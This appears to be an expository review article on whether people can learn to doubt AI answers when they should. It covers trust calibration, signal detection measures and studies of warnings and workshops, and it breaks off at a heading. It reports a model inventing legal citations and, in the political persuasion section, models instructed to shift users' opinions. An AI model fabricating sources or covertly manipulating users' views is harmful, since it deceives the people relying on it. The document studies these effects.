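# Can people be trained to know when to doubt an AI? Instruction, experience of errors, and calibrated vigilance

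## What is calibrated vigilance, and how can it be told from general suspicion?

Calibrated vigilance means doubting and checking an AI system more where it is more likely to be wrong, and less where it is likely to be right. It applies to anyone who has to decide, case by case, whether to accept a system's answers or recommendations, such as a doctor using a diagnostic program, a student using a chatbot, or a driver using a navigation app. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have made this an everyday decision. Their wrong answers are as fluent as their right ones, and users often have no quick way to tell them apart. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) give the example of lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had made up.

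Teachers, employers and software companies try to prevent such mistakes by warning users, running courses, or letting people practise with a system that fails. Any of these may make people more doubtful. It is harder to establish whether they doubt the AI when they should, because a person who has become suspicious of everything also catches more errors.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is what a person believes or feels about how far she can depend on an AI. Reliance is whether she accepts, checks or rejects its output. The two can easily differ. A tourist may have little faith in a translation app but still use it at a pharmacy because nobody there speaks her language. At home, she may trust the same app more but use it less because she can ask a bilingual friend. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude that guides reliance but doesn't fully determine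 it, because time pressure, effort and self-confidence also affect what people do. Researchers usually measure trust with rating scales, and reliance by recording people's decisions.

The idea of calibrated trust comes from research on industrial automation. Kraus (2019), in *The more you know*, traces it to a 1987 paper by Muir and defines it as trust that corresponds exactly to what a system can do. In much of the early experimental work, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could control it by hand or use automatic controllers that sometimes failed. Lee and Moray modelled how operators' trust rose and fell, and how they chose between manual and automatic control. John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reported four experiments with such a plant. A fault affected trust over several trials. Trust, together with the operators' confidence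 in their own manual skill and their individual leanings, accounted for between 61% and 87% of the variation in their use of the controllers. Operators also monitored the automation more often when they distrusted it. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, repeated experiments that Muir and Moray had run in the 1990s. The results contradicted part of their account of how trust develops, but confirmed that trust lost to a fault can recover with error-free experience. On this view, people learn how much to trust a system from its record and keep revising that trust.

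Calibrated vigilance requires more than a match between average trust and average performance. Lee and See added two requirements. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and *specificity* is how closely it follows particular functions or changing circumstances. Suppose someone correctly believes that a chatbot is right four times in five. If she holds the same belief about its recipes, its arithmetic and its legal citations, her trust is calibrated on average but doesn't help her decide which answer to check.

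"Calibration" can also describe the AI itself, which causes some confusion. An AI is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that nine in ten of its "90% confident" answers are correct. Calibrated trust is a property of the user, and either can exist without the other. A user may ignore an accurate confidence figure, or may trust a badly calibrated system appropriately after learning that its "95% sure" means something like 70%. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, use both senses and point out that even accurate confidence is only a likelihood, so a low-confidence prediction can turn out right and a high-confidence one wrong. For the user, stated confidence is one cue, an observable sign that may predict whether an answer is correct.

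### The ways of relying badly

*Overreliance* is accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole, even though she may have the expertise to act differently. *Underreliance* is rejecting an answer when it is right. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, mention a person who wrongly disregards an autopilot's warning. Both terms describe behaviour and imply nothing about what the person felt.

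*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated aid without properly weighing other evidence. For example, a driver with this bias takes the turn shown on the navigation screen despite a "road closed" sign at the corner. The bias leads to two kinds of error. A *commission error* is following a wrong recommendation, as when a writer accepts a spelling checker's "correction" of a correctly spelled surname. She makes an *omission error* when she misses a problem because the automation did not report it, such as sending a letter with "form" where she meant "from" because nothing was underlined.

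*Complacency* is checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. For example, an office worker whose software has produced accurate minutes for months stops comparing them with her notes, though the software still occasionally gets a figure wrong. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, observe that many researchers infer complacency only after someone has missed a failure. This seems somewhat circular, because the supposed effect becomes part of the definition. The alternative is to compare how often a person checks with how often she should. This is harder, because somebody has to work out the right rate, but it correctly classifies the office worker who never checks as complacent even in a year without errors. It also avoids calling a colleague complacent when she checks sensibly and still misses an error.

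In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They also concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. However, the review predates language models, and training that cannot prevent a bias might still reduce it.

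### Discrimination and response bias

A person can easily trade one of these failures for another. Someone who accepts no answers eliminates overreliance but also rejects every right answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that such a user would have the lowest possible "false trust" (acceptance of wrong answers) but would be undesirable.

Researchers separate vigilance from suspicion using signal detection theory, a method for studying how people pick out signals from noise. It splits a person's behaviour into *discrimination*, which is how well she tells the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and *response bias*, which is her general readiness to accept or reject answers, whatever their quality.

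In a simple model, each answer leaves the user with an impression of how sound it is. Right answers tend to leave a better impression than wrong ones, but with a lot of overlap, so her impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for right answers and one for wrong. She sets a threshold and accepts any answer whose impression is above it. Discrimination, or d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the curves, in standard deviations. At d' = 0 the curves coincide and the person cannot tell signal from noise at all, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains. Moving the threshold makes her more or less suspicious but does not change the curves.

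Nobody can observe the curves directly, but two rates are enough to estimate the distance: H, the share of right answers that the user accepts, and F, the share of wrong answers that she accepts. The formula is

d' = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 40% becomes −0.25. The usual measure of response bias, c, is the average of the same two numbers with the sign reversed, so that a negative c means a readiness to accept and a positive c a readiness to reject. Some researchers count the rejection of a wrong answer as the "hit" instead. The value of d' comes out the same.

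The method assumes that both curves are equally wide. If they are not, a change of threshold alone can look like a change in discrimination. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% are also a problem because they have no finite z. The common correction is to add half a case to each count and a whole case to each total, as *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does for people guessing whether a teammate is an AI. When the numbers of right and wrong answers are very unequal, this correction distorts d'. For example, someone who accepts all of 80 right and 20 wrong answers gets a d' of about 0.5 without having discriminated between them.

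### A hundred questions

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. When a user rejects an answer, she solves the question herself and gets it right half the time. The table shows the results for four kinds of user.

| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Solved alone | Score | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | none | 80 | undefined | undefined |
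| Rejects 30% at random | 56 | 14 | 15 of 30 | 71 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Rejects 60% of wrong answers, 10% of right ones | 72 | 8 | 10 of 20 | 82 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Rejects 90% of wrong answers, 40% of right ones | 48 | 2 | 25 of 50 | 73 | 1.5 | +0.5 |

The random doubter catches six of the AI's twenty errors but scores nine points lower than someone who accepts everything, because she doubts right and wrong answers at the same rate and most of the answers are right. Even a person who knew that the AI was wrong one time in five, and rejected one answer in five at random, would score only 74. The discerning user has almost the same response bias as the random doubter, but she rejects wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. Her d' is 1.28 − (−0.25), or about 1.5, and she scores 82.

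Suppose this discerning user takes a course of alarming stories about AI mistakes, and then rejects 90% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. Her overreliance has dropped from 40% to 10%, and her trust ratings have presumably dropped too. The course would look like a great success to anyone who checked only those figures. But her d' is still about 1.5 (0.25 − (−1.28)), and her score has fallen from 82 to 73, well below what she would have got by accepting everything. Lower trust is therefore not evidence that training has worked, and neither is a fall in overreliance on its own.

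Two points is also a modest gain for fairly good discrimination, because the AI gives four right answers for every wrong one. Rejecting a wrong answer gains half a point on average and rejecting a right one loses half a point, so doubt helps only if the user rejects wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which she rejects right ones. For an AI that is right on 95 questions in 100, the ratio must exceed nineteen to one. So as AI systems improve, blanket suspicion does more harm, and a user needs sharper discrimination to do better than she would by accepting every answer.

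The value of doubt also depends on how well she does alone. A specialist who solves nine questions in ten gains 0.9 of a point on average by rejecting a wrong answer and loses only 0.1 by rejecting a right one, so against this AI even random doubt would help her. This assumes she has the same chance on every question. If she tends to fail on the same questions as the AI, catching its errors is worth less. Ma and colleagues applied this idea in an experiment in which 293 people predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers estimated each participant's chance of being right from similar cases, and used it with the AI's confidence to steer the participant towards whichever was more likely to be right. This led to more appropriate reliance on the AI than showing its confidence alone, especially when its recommendation was wrong.

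The users in the table can be compared with real people in *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it contradicted a person's own judgement, people adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. By the formulas, those averages give a d' of roughly 0.4 and a c of about +0.6, which means weak discrimination and a strong lean towards rejection. With the hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time, barely better than chance, against 87% for the AI. They would have done better by taking more of its advice, so a warning about AI errors would have been the wrong intervention.

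The figures show that more doubt cannot be the default goal of training. They don't show that people in general trust AI too little, because they cover cases where people had a judgement of their own to defend. Someone who turns to a chatbot because she has no idea of the answer is in a different position.

### What a good test of training needs

The main requirement, as the example implies, is that people face both right and wrong AI answers and that the experimenter knows which are which. On a test made up only of errors, whoever rejects the most answers scores best. In their survey of attempts to calibrate trust, Wischnewski and colleagues left out studies that merely compared trust with and without some explanation of the system, because nobody can judge whether a rise in trust is appropriate without knowing what the system can do. Reporting is often lopsided too. *From Trust to Appropriate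 Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that set out to measure appropriate reliance and found that 13 reported overreliance separately, but only eight reported underreliance.

Scores also depend on what share of the AI's answers are wrong. Experimenters who want plenty of errors to study might make half the answers wrong. On such a test, the discerning user and the suspicious user from the table would both score 62.5, so the results would not show the difference between them. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that measures of accuracy and of agreement with the AI do not reveal whether a design has shifted the user's threshold. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting H and F separately, or d' and c, and by noting how often the AI would be wrong in normal use.

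An untrained comparison group is necessary because people change during an experiment even without training. The operators of the pasteurisation plant adjusted their trust from trial to trial just by experiencing faults. If trained participants get better at spotting errors between the first question and the last, some or all of the gain may come from answering the questions. Researchers can subtract that part by randomly assigning some participants to a group that sees the same answers without the training.

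Studies need to record behaviour as well as ratings because, as Raees and Papangelis note, users can express high trust in a system that agrees with them without any sign that their reliance is appropriate. Behaviour is not simple to measure either, since a person who gives the same answer as the AI may have adopted it or may have already thought so. To tell these apart, 20 of the 22 experiments had people answer first, then see the AI's answer, then revise if they wished. But asking for an independent answer first is itself a known way to reduce reliance on AI, as Ma and colleagues mention, so the measurement tends to lower reliance, just like much of the training. The procedure is also quite unlike ordinary chatbot use.

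Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a chatbot's reply may reach a sound conclusion but get one date wrong, so "accepted" and "rejected" no longer describe what the user did with it. They propose planting known errors in the AI's output, comparing how often people rely on it with how often it is correct, and tracking whether users verify it. Tracking verification seems especially useful for studying vigilance, because a count of acceptances doesn't distinguish users who open the source before accepting an answer from those who accept it without looking.

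Finally, a good test should be repeated later. If a fault lowers trust for several trials and error-free experience then restores it, a test given minutes after people have seen an AI fail may detect only a temporary dip in trust, which can look much like a lasting gain in discrimination. Raees and Papangelis found the development of reliance over time under-explored, and most of their 22 experiments used novices. The 96 papers that Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed contained 61 laboratory studies, 40 online studies and no field studies.

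## Does a short warning that AI makes mistakes change what people do?

Chatbot companies often put a line of small print near the text box saying that answers may be wrong. Schools hand out fact sheets about AI, and some employers ask staff to read a page of guidance before they start. These measures take a few minutes at most and rest on the assumption that people who know an AI can be wrong will examine its answers more carefully. In experiments, such short messages sometimes change behaviour. Whether people then reject more wrong answers, more right ones or both seems to depend a good deal on the task.

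### A four-minute text about ChatGPT

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a fact sheet on Estonian students in their last year of school. Of the 42 who completed the online questionnaire, 36 remained after the researchers dropped five who had spent less than 30 seconds on the text and one who had rushed through everything. Seventeen of the 36 had been randomly assigned to read only a short introduction to ChatGPT and its uses. The other 19 read the same introduction and an explanation of how ChatGPT produces text by predicting the next word, how to write a good prompt, and where ChatGPT fails. The section on failures included screenshots of invented facts and failed logic problems, described ChatGPT's confident tone when it is wrong, and gave tips such as checking facts elsewhere. The full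 text took 4.3 minutes to read on average, and the introduction alone took 0.9.

All 36 students then worked on eight puzzles from a mathematics competition for pupils four or five years younger. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of a real ChatGPT answer; four were right and four were wrong. Students could either use that answer or refuse it and choose from a list of four others. The researchers left ChatGPT's answer off the list to discourage students from refusing by habit and solving everything alone. This meant that anyone who refused a right answer was certain to get the puzzle wrong.

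| | Full text (19 students) | Introduction only (17 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Right answers rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| d' from the group averages | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| c from the group averages | −0.2 | −0.5 |

The difference in right answers rejected was statistically significant (p = 0.025), but the difference in wrong answers accepted was not. The students who read the full text were more inclined to reject answers, and they were no better, if anything worse, at telling ChatGPT's right answers from its wrong ones. They chose correctly between accepting and rejecting 57% of the time, against 62.5% for the others. The gap would widen with a more accurate AI. If ChatGPT had been right on 80% of the puzzles, and the students' rates of accepting right and wrong answers had stayed the same, the figures would have been 61% and 74%.

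So the text seems to have made people more suspicious without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. But the study had only 36 participants, and it gives some evidence of added suspicion and almost none on whether discrimination improved or worsened. The significant result rests on rejections of right answers, which made up 28 of 76 decisions in one group and 13 of 68 in the other. For acceptance of wrong answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13, so the text could have helped a lot or done some harm. Even on the generous assumption that all 288 decisions were independent, the difference in d', the measure of discrimination, is less than 0.4, with a margin of error of about 0.6. The shift in response bias is slightly larger than its margin of error. The choice of puzzles also mattered, since two of the four right answers drew 31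 of the 41 rejections.

The simplest explanation for the extra rejections still seems to be that reading about ChatGPT's flaws made students generally averse to it. Puppart and Aru, who found the rejections hard to explain, considered this but set it aside because aversion should also have lowered the acceptance of wrong answers. That acceptance did fall by seven points, although there were too few students to tell whether the fall was real.

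It is easier to see why the text did not improve discrimination between right and wrong answers. Students read that ChatGPT sometimes fails at simple mathematical and logical problems, and one of the screenshots showed it failing a puzzle from the same competition's archive. But all eight test puzzles were of this kind, so the warning gave students as much reason to doubt the four right answers as the four wrong ones.

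She could still have worked through each solution and looked for the mistake. The text doesn't seem to have encouraged this, since its readers spent no longer on their decisions than the control group did. It's also unclear whether more time would have helped. Students who spent longer on wrong answers accepted fewer of them, but students who spent longer on right answers also rejected more of them. These are only correlations, and hard puzzles may have made students both slower and more doubtful. Students rejected wrong answers 69 times, but went on to choose the correct answer in only 22 of those cases.

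Another possibility is that the students learned little new about errors. Those who read the full text rated themselves better informed than the control group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limitations, though that part of the text was long and illustrated.

Two earlier experiments had more hopeful results. Chiang and Yin's *You'd Better Stop!* (2021) studied people using machine-learning models on cases unlike those the models were trained on. According to Puppart and Aru, a short warning that the AI performs worse on unfamiliar data significantly reduced overreliance. They mention no result for underreliance, so people may simply have become more suspicious of all the AI's advice. Still, this warning had an advantage over the Estonian text, because it gave people a reason to doubt the AI more in some cases than in others.

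Morrill and Noetel (2023) tested a five-minute text on AI literacy, which means knowing how AI systems work and fail and being able to use and judge them. Puppart and Aru report that the text reduced both overreliance and underreliance, which would be evidence that people got better at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones. However, their one-sentence summary refers to both over- and underreliance "on incorrect AI recommendations". Rejecting an incorrect recommendation is not a mistake, so it is unclear how Morrill and Noetel measured underreliance.

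### Does the wording matter?

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested messages of only a sentence or two, on far more people. In three experiments, participants played doctors detecting an invented disease in pictures of tissue samples. Each picture showed dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. For the first 60 pictures, a simulated AI's recommendation, "positive" or "negative", appeared above the sample. It was wrong on ten of them, all with a narrow majority of 60% to 40% for the same colour. The researchers then tested whether participants had learned to repeat the AI's mistake by having them classify 25 more pictures without it.

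The first experiment compared three groups of university students. One group read only that the AI gave recommendations. Another also read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, and a third also read that 80% were correct. In the second experiment, everyone read that AI systems can help reduce human error, and half also read that these systems "are not infallible" and may be biased or give wrong recommendations. The third experiment repeated this comparison and added a group that read the warning but worked without the AI throughout. The table shows how often participants misclassified the samples that the AI got wrong.

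| Experiment | Message | Errors with the AI on | Errors after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 people) | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | about 14% |
| 3 (243 people) | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

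In the first experiment, the "20% wrong" message seems to have worked best. Participants who saw no figure followed the AI more and more as they went on, while those who read the "20% wrong" message stayed about as cautious as they had been at the start. The gap between these two groups was significant in the second half of the assisted pictures. Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to state an AI's error rate than its accuracy. Their data hardly support this, because the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.997 in that half). They also describe earlier experiments by Kim and Song, in which people who read either the error rate or the accuracy were less likely to accept an AI's suggestions than people who read no figure, with no difference between the two ways of stating it.

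The general warning is even harder to assess. In the second experiment, it cut errors from about 30% to 17% while participants had the AI's wrong advice in front of them. In the third, with the same task and warning, it cut them from 35% to 32%, which was not a significant difference. After the AI was turned off, unwarned participants still made more errors than people who had never had it, while warned participants did not differ significantly from that group. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning protected people from absorbing the AI's bias. But testing the warning requires comparing warned with unwarned participants, and the difference between their error rates at that stage, 15% against 24%, was not significant either. It may be real, since it points the same way as in the second experiment.

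The first experiment also gives a reason to doubt that people follow wrong advice because they overestimate the AI. Afterwards, participants estimated how often the AI had been wrong, which was about 17% of the time. Those who had read no figure guessed 22%, compared with 27% in the "20% wrong" group and 35% in the "80% correct" group. Their estimate was the most accurate, yet they followed the AI's wrong recommendations most often, so knowing the overall error rate did not help them recognize which answers to doubt.

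Vicente and Matute advise caution in using explicit warnings. They cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues (2024) in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model. A warning can thus outweigh what people see of a system's performance. Companies that attach the same warning to every product may lead people to avoid the good ones.

### Whether people can check the answer

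The tissue experiments did record both kinds of mistake, and they showed no visible harm from the warnings. The best comparison is with the mirror-image samples, which had an equally narrow majority for the other colour and which the AI classified correctly. In the first experiment, participants misclassified 7% of these after reading "20% wrong" and 5% after reading no figure. In the second, they misclassified about 6% with or without the warning. By the formulas, d' on these two kinds of sample was about 2.6 with the "20% wrong" message and 2.2 with no figure. With the general warning, d' was higher in the second experiment (about 2.5, against 2.1 without it) and slightly lower in the third (2.1, against 2.3).

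Two of the three experiments seem to show what the Estonian one did not, that a warning improved discrimination, but participants could see the answer in the picture. Vicente and Matute note that in their earlier work, people doing this kind of task alone made errors on no more than 6% of samples. Someone who distrusted the AI completely and just looked at the cells would have rejected nearly all of its wrong recommendations and agreed with nearly all of its right ones, so the experiments could hardly have detected any harm from suspicion. When the warning worked, it probably got people to look at the sample instead of the label. That is useful, because many real AI mistakes can be caught by looking, such as a summary that contradicts the document next to it. But the experiments don't show what a warning does for someone who cannot see the answer for herself.

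In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave about 400 online participants two hard tasks. Participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and estimated the number of chickpeas and of jellybeans in two glass jars. They answered, read advice from GPT-4o (an OpenAI model), and answered again. The researchers randomly chose a good or bad version of the advice. For a quarter of the participants, each piece of advice ended with a disclaimer telling them to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem" because the model might not know the full context.

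On the logic questions, the disclaimer seems to have helped people both accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Among people whose first answer differed from the advice, the share who switched to right advice rose from 66% to 71%, and the share who switched to wrong advice fell from 56% to 44%. These shares imply that d' rose from about 0.3 to 0.7, with little change in response bias. People who read the disclaimer were also the only group that gained less confidence when they followed wrong advice than when they followed right advice.

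The result was different in the jar task. Bo and colleagues counted participants as relying on the advice if they moved more than a given fraction of the way towards it. When that fraction was set at half, the disclaimer lowered the use of helpful advice from 80% to 74% and the use of unhelpful advice from 61% to 53%. Neither change was significant, and d' stayed at just under 0.6. This pattern is consistent with participants becoming more suspicious of advice in general without getting better at telling helpful advice from unhelpful advice.

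Differences in what users could check may explain the contrast. A reader who doubts an argument about a logic question can test it against the text, but nobody can count beans hidden behind other beans. The same explanation fits the tissue samples, which users could check at a glance, and the Estonian puzzles, where most students who rejected a wrong answer then failed to find the right one. This is a guess, because the logic questions and the jars also differed in other ways, including the length of the advice and how people answered. None of these researchers varied how easily people could check an answer while keeping everything else the same.

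The result for the logic questions is also fragile. Bo and colleagues judged each design by the rate at which people followed right advice divided by the rate at which they followed wrong advice. They tested the disclaimer, a design that highlighted uncertain words, and one that held back the final answer. With several definitions of reliance for the jars, this made twelve comparisons with the control group. Only the disclaimer on the logic questions differed significantly (p = 0.04), and one such result in twelve could easily be chance. None of the designs differed significantly from plain advice in final accuracy.

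The ratio can also mislead, because it can rise when people only become more suspicious. A user who accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones has a ratio of 2.25. If she becomes more suspicious and accepts only 60% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the ratio rises to 6, although her d' is still about 1.5. This hardly matters for the disclaimer, since people followed more right advice and less wrong advice, but it would matter for a design that lowered both.

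Bo and colleagues also expect the effect of a fixed disclaimer to wear off, as people learn to ignore an alarm that sounds regardless of danger. Participants in their study saw the disclaimer only four times, whereas someone who uses a chatbot at work may see the same line thousands of times, mostly beside correct answers. The researchers suggest showing disclaimers only where errors are especially likely, so that a warning would indicate a higher risk of error.

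An average can also hide opposite effects on different people. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes a tutorial meant to show people that AI advice can be wrong. Overall, it did not significantly change their performance or their reliance on the AI. But participants who had overrated their own performance beforehand relied on the AI more appropriately afterwards, while those who had underrated themselves did worse and relied on it less appropriately. People whose opinion of their own performance rose between the two rounds tended to get worse. A possible reason is that learning an adviser is fallible may lead people to think better of their own judgement, whether or not that judgement is good.

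But part of this pattern could be a statistical artefact. People who underrated themselves in the first round include many who happened to score unusually well, and they would tend to score lower in the second round with or without a tutorial. Likewise, people who overrated themselves include many who happened to score unusually badly, and they would tend to score higher. If the effect is real, the same warning would help some users and mislead others, and an experimenter who looked only at the average would conclude that it did nothing.

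### Warnings about motive

All these warnings concerned unintentional errors, but an AI can also mislead people because someone has instructed it to. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning that covers this case. Across two experiments, 3,208 Americans gave their opinion on a political question, talked with a language model for at least three exchanges, and gave their opinion again. The model, instructed to change their minds, argued against their original position or, if they had started near the middle, in a randomly chosen direction. The first experiment used GPT-4.1 and questions about housing policy, and the second used Grok 4.5 and fifteen topics ranging from the minimum wage to the death penalty.

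Before the conversation, some participants read in a paragraph that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, sometimes make honest mistakes, and may have motives other than giving accurate information. They also read that models "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate" and may present only one side of an issue. In the second experiment, a further group also learned that this model had instructions to persuade them, and in which direction.

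The warnings cut the change in opinion by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%). Unwarned participants moved by about eight points on average on a 100-point scale, and the warnings reduced this by about two points. The 48% figure is higher than these averages imply because Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage for each topic and type of argument before combining them, and opinions moved much further on some topics than on others. General trust in generative AI fell by less than one point, which was not statistically significant.

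A warning about motive might plausibly work better than one about error, which leaves people to guess which answers are wrong and in what way. Someone who suspects a motive can tell from the conversation itself which way the model is steering her and discount what it says accordingly. Orchinik and Rand drew on an older theory that people resist persuasion once they recognise that somebody is trying to persuade them.

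Their experiments don't show that mentioning motive caused the effect, though, because the paragraph also mentioned honest mistakes and no group read a version about mistakes only. The specific warning told people that this model had instructions to persuade them, and in which direction. If recognising intent were what mattered, one might expect that warning to have a stronger effect, but it reduced the change in opinion by 3.5 points and the general one by 3.2. Both estimates are imprecise, so the experiments could have missed a moderate difference. They also measured a different outcome from the other experiments. A change in political opinion isn't right or wrong in the way that the answer to a puzzle is, so the 48% can't be compared with a reduction in wrong answers accepted.

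The experiments also cannot show whether warned people distinguished good arguments from bad ones. Every participant talked to a model set up to persuade them, and success was measured by how little their views changed. Someone who ignored the model entirely would therefore have got the best possible score. The first experiment did compare factual with emotional appeals, which comes closest to a difference in quality, but the warning's effect did not vary significantly across topics or types of argument. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, since a one-sided selection of true facts can mislead, just as an emotional appeal can.

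Orchinik and Rand see the steady trust ratings as a sign that the warning was at least partly targeted. The ratings are evidence against a collapse of trust in AI, but people who still trust AI in general may resist true and useful claims from a model. Other researchers have used conversations with language models to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Nobody knows yet whether this warning would make those conversations less effective too, and Orchinik and Rand identify the effect on beneficial persuasion as a question for further work.

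Psychologists have had the same argument about misinformation. In some online games, players learn the tricks of fake news by producing it themselves. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news*, used signal detection methods to reanalyse experiments on such games. They found that players became more likely to call any headline false, including true ones, but no better at telling the two apart. Simchon and colleagues (2025) replied with *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, which pooled a larger set of experiments on games and related training. They found better discrimination and no general shift towards disbelief. Both analyses were possible because the experiments had used true headlines as well as false ones. An equivalent test of the warning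 about persuasion would assign some warned participants to talk to a model instructed to persuade and others to a model instructed to give a fair account, then compare how much each group's views changed.

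## Do longer courses and workshops do better?

A four-minute text can tell people that an AI makes mistakes, but it leaves no time to practise finding them. A teacher with an hour or more can let people question a real chatbot, judge its replies and discuss what went wrong. Researchers have studied such teaching in courses lasting from 15 minutes to 20 hours. None of them compared a short and a long version of the same course, so any conclusion about length rests on courses that also differ in content, students and tests.

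### A workshop for French pupils

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school a two-hour workshop on using chatbots. It covered how language models generate text and why a fluent reply can be wrong or incomplete. The pupils discussed common faults in chatbot replies, then practised in small groups. Each group received a goal and a first prompt (the instruction typed into the chatbot). They predicted whether the prompt would produce a satisfactory reply, tried it, judged the result, and rewrote the prompt or asked a further question if needed. None of these exercises was practice for the later test.

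Two days later, these pupils and others who had not attended the workshop worked on six science problems with a chatbot, mostly GPT-4o mini. Each problem came on paper with a suggested prompt. Half of the prompts contained everything the chatbot needed, and the rest were "underspecified", meaning that they left out important information and were likely to produce a generic or incomplete reply. The pupils did not know about this difference. They could use the suggested prompt or write their own. They then judged whether the reply was correct, asked further questions if they wished, and wrote a final answer in their own words.

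| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompts accepted | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Well-specified prompts accepted | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Follow-up questions after accepting an underspecified prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average d' for prompts | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| c from the group averages | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Final score (out of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Trained pupils accepted fewer underspecified prompts, and when they did accept one, they were twice as likely to ask a follow-up question. They were also better at judging the replies. Underspecified prompts produced poorer replies, and trained pupils' judgments of whether a reply was correct depended more on the quality of the prompt.

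The distinction between discrimination and response bias applies to prompts as well as answers. Acceptance was 15 percentage points lower for underspecified prompts and five points lower for well-specified ones. Neither the difference between these gaps (p = 0.228) nor the difference in d' (p = 0.150) was significant, so the apparent improvement in discrimination may be due to chance.

Clerc and colleagues also report that response bias did not differ between the groups. However, they measured it with β, which barely changes when discrimination is weak, even if people become much more inclined to reject. The acceptance rates in the table give both groups a β of about 0.8, although c differs noticeably. So the workshop may well have made participants somewhat more suspicious in general.

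The follow-up questions leave a similar doubt, because pupils who had learned to ask more questions about every reply would have produced the same result. The comparison covers only cases where pupils had accepted an underspecified prompt. The judgements of correctness are better evidence of discrimination, because the trained pupils responded significantly differently to good and bad material (p = 0.012). This comparison also includes only the prompts that pupils accepted. Trained pupils had rejected more of the bad prompts, so the two groups judged slightly different selections of replies.

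The workshop seems to have had another benefit, which d' does not measure. Untrained pupils' answers were 4.3 points worse when they replaced a well-specified prompt with their own than when they accepted one, while trained pupils' answers were 1.6 points better. Asking follow-up questions was also associated with better answers, by about five points out of 20, but only among trained pupils. These are correlations, and the first probably rests on few pupils, since most accepted the well-specified prompts. But they fit the idea that a course can make rejecting an answer more worthwhile by teaching people what to do next, even if it doesn't make them better at spotting wrong answers.

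These results assume that the two groups were alike to begin with, which is uncertain. The school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so a stronger class or a better science teacher could explain part of the difference. The groups gave similar answers to a questionnaire about AI beforehand, but Clerc and colleagues could not rule out a difference in scientific ability. Their statistical tests also treat pupils as independent, although classmates share teachers and lessons. This probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

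Drop-out may be a more serious problem. Of the 162 pupils who started, 19 did not finish all six problems and 27 attended the workshop but missed the test. Those 27 were about a quarter of the workshop's attendees. The trained pupils in the results had therefore all turned up twice at the end of the school year, while the others had to turn up only once. If pupils who miss school at that time of year are also less careful workers, their absence would make the workshop look more effective than it was.

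The two-day delay gave any momentary alarm about AI time to fade, but it is far too short to show a lasting habit.

### Doctors with 20 hours of training

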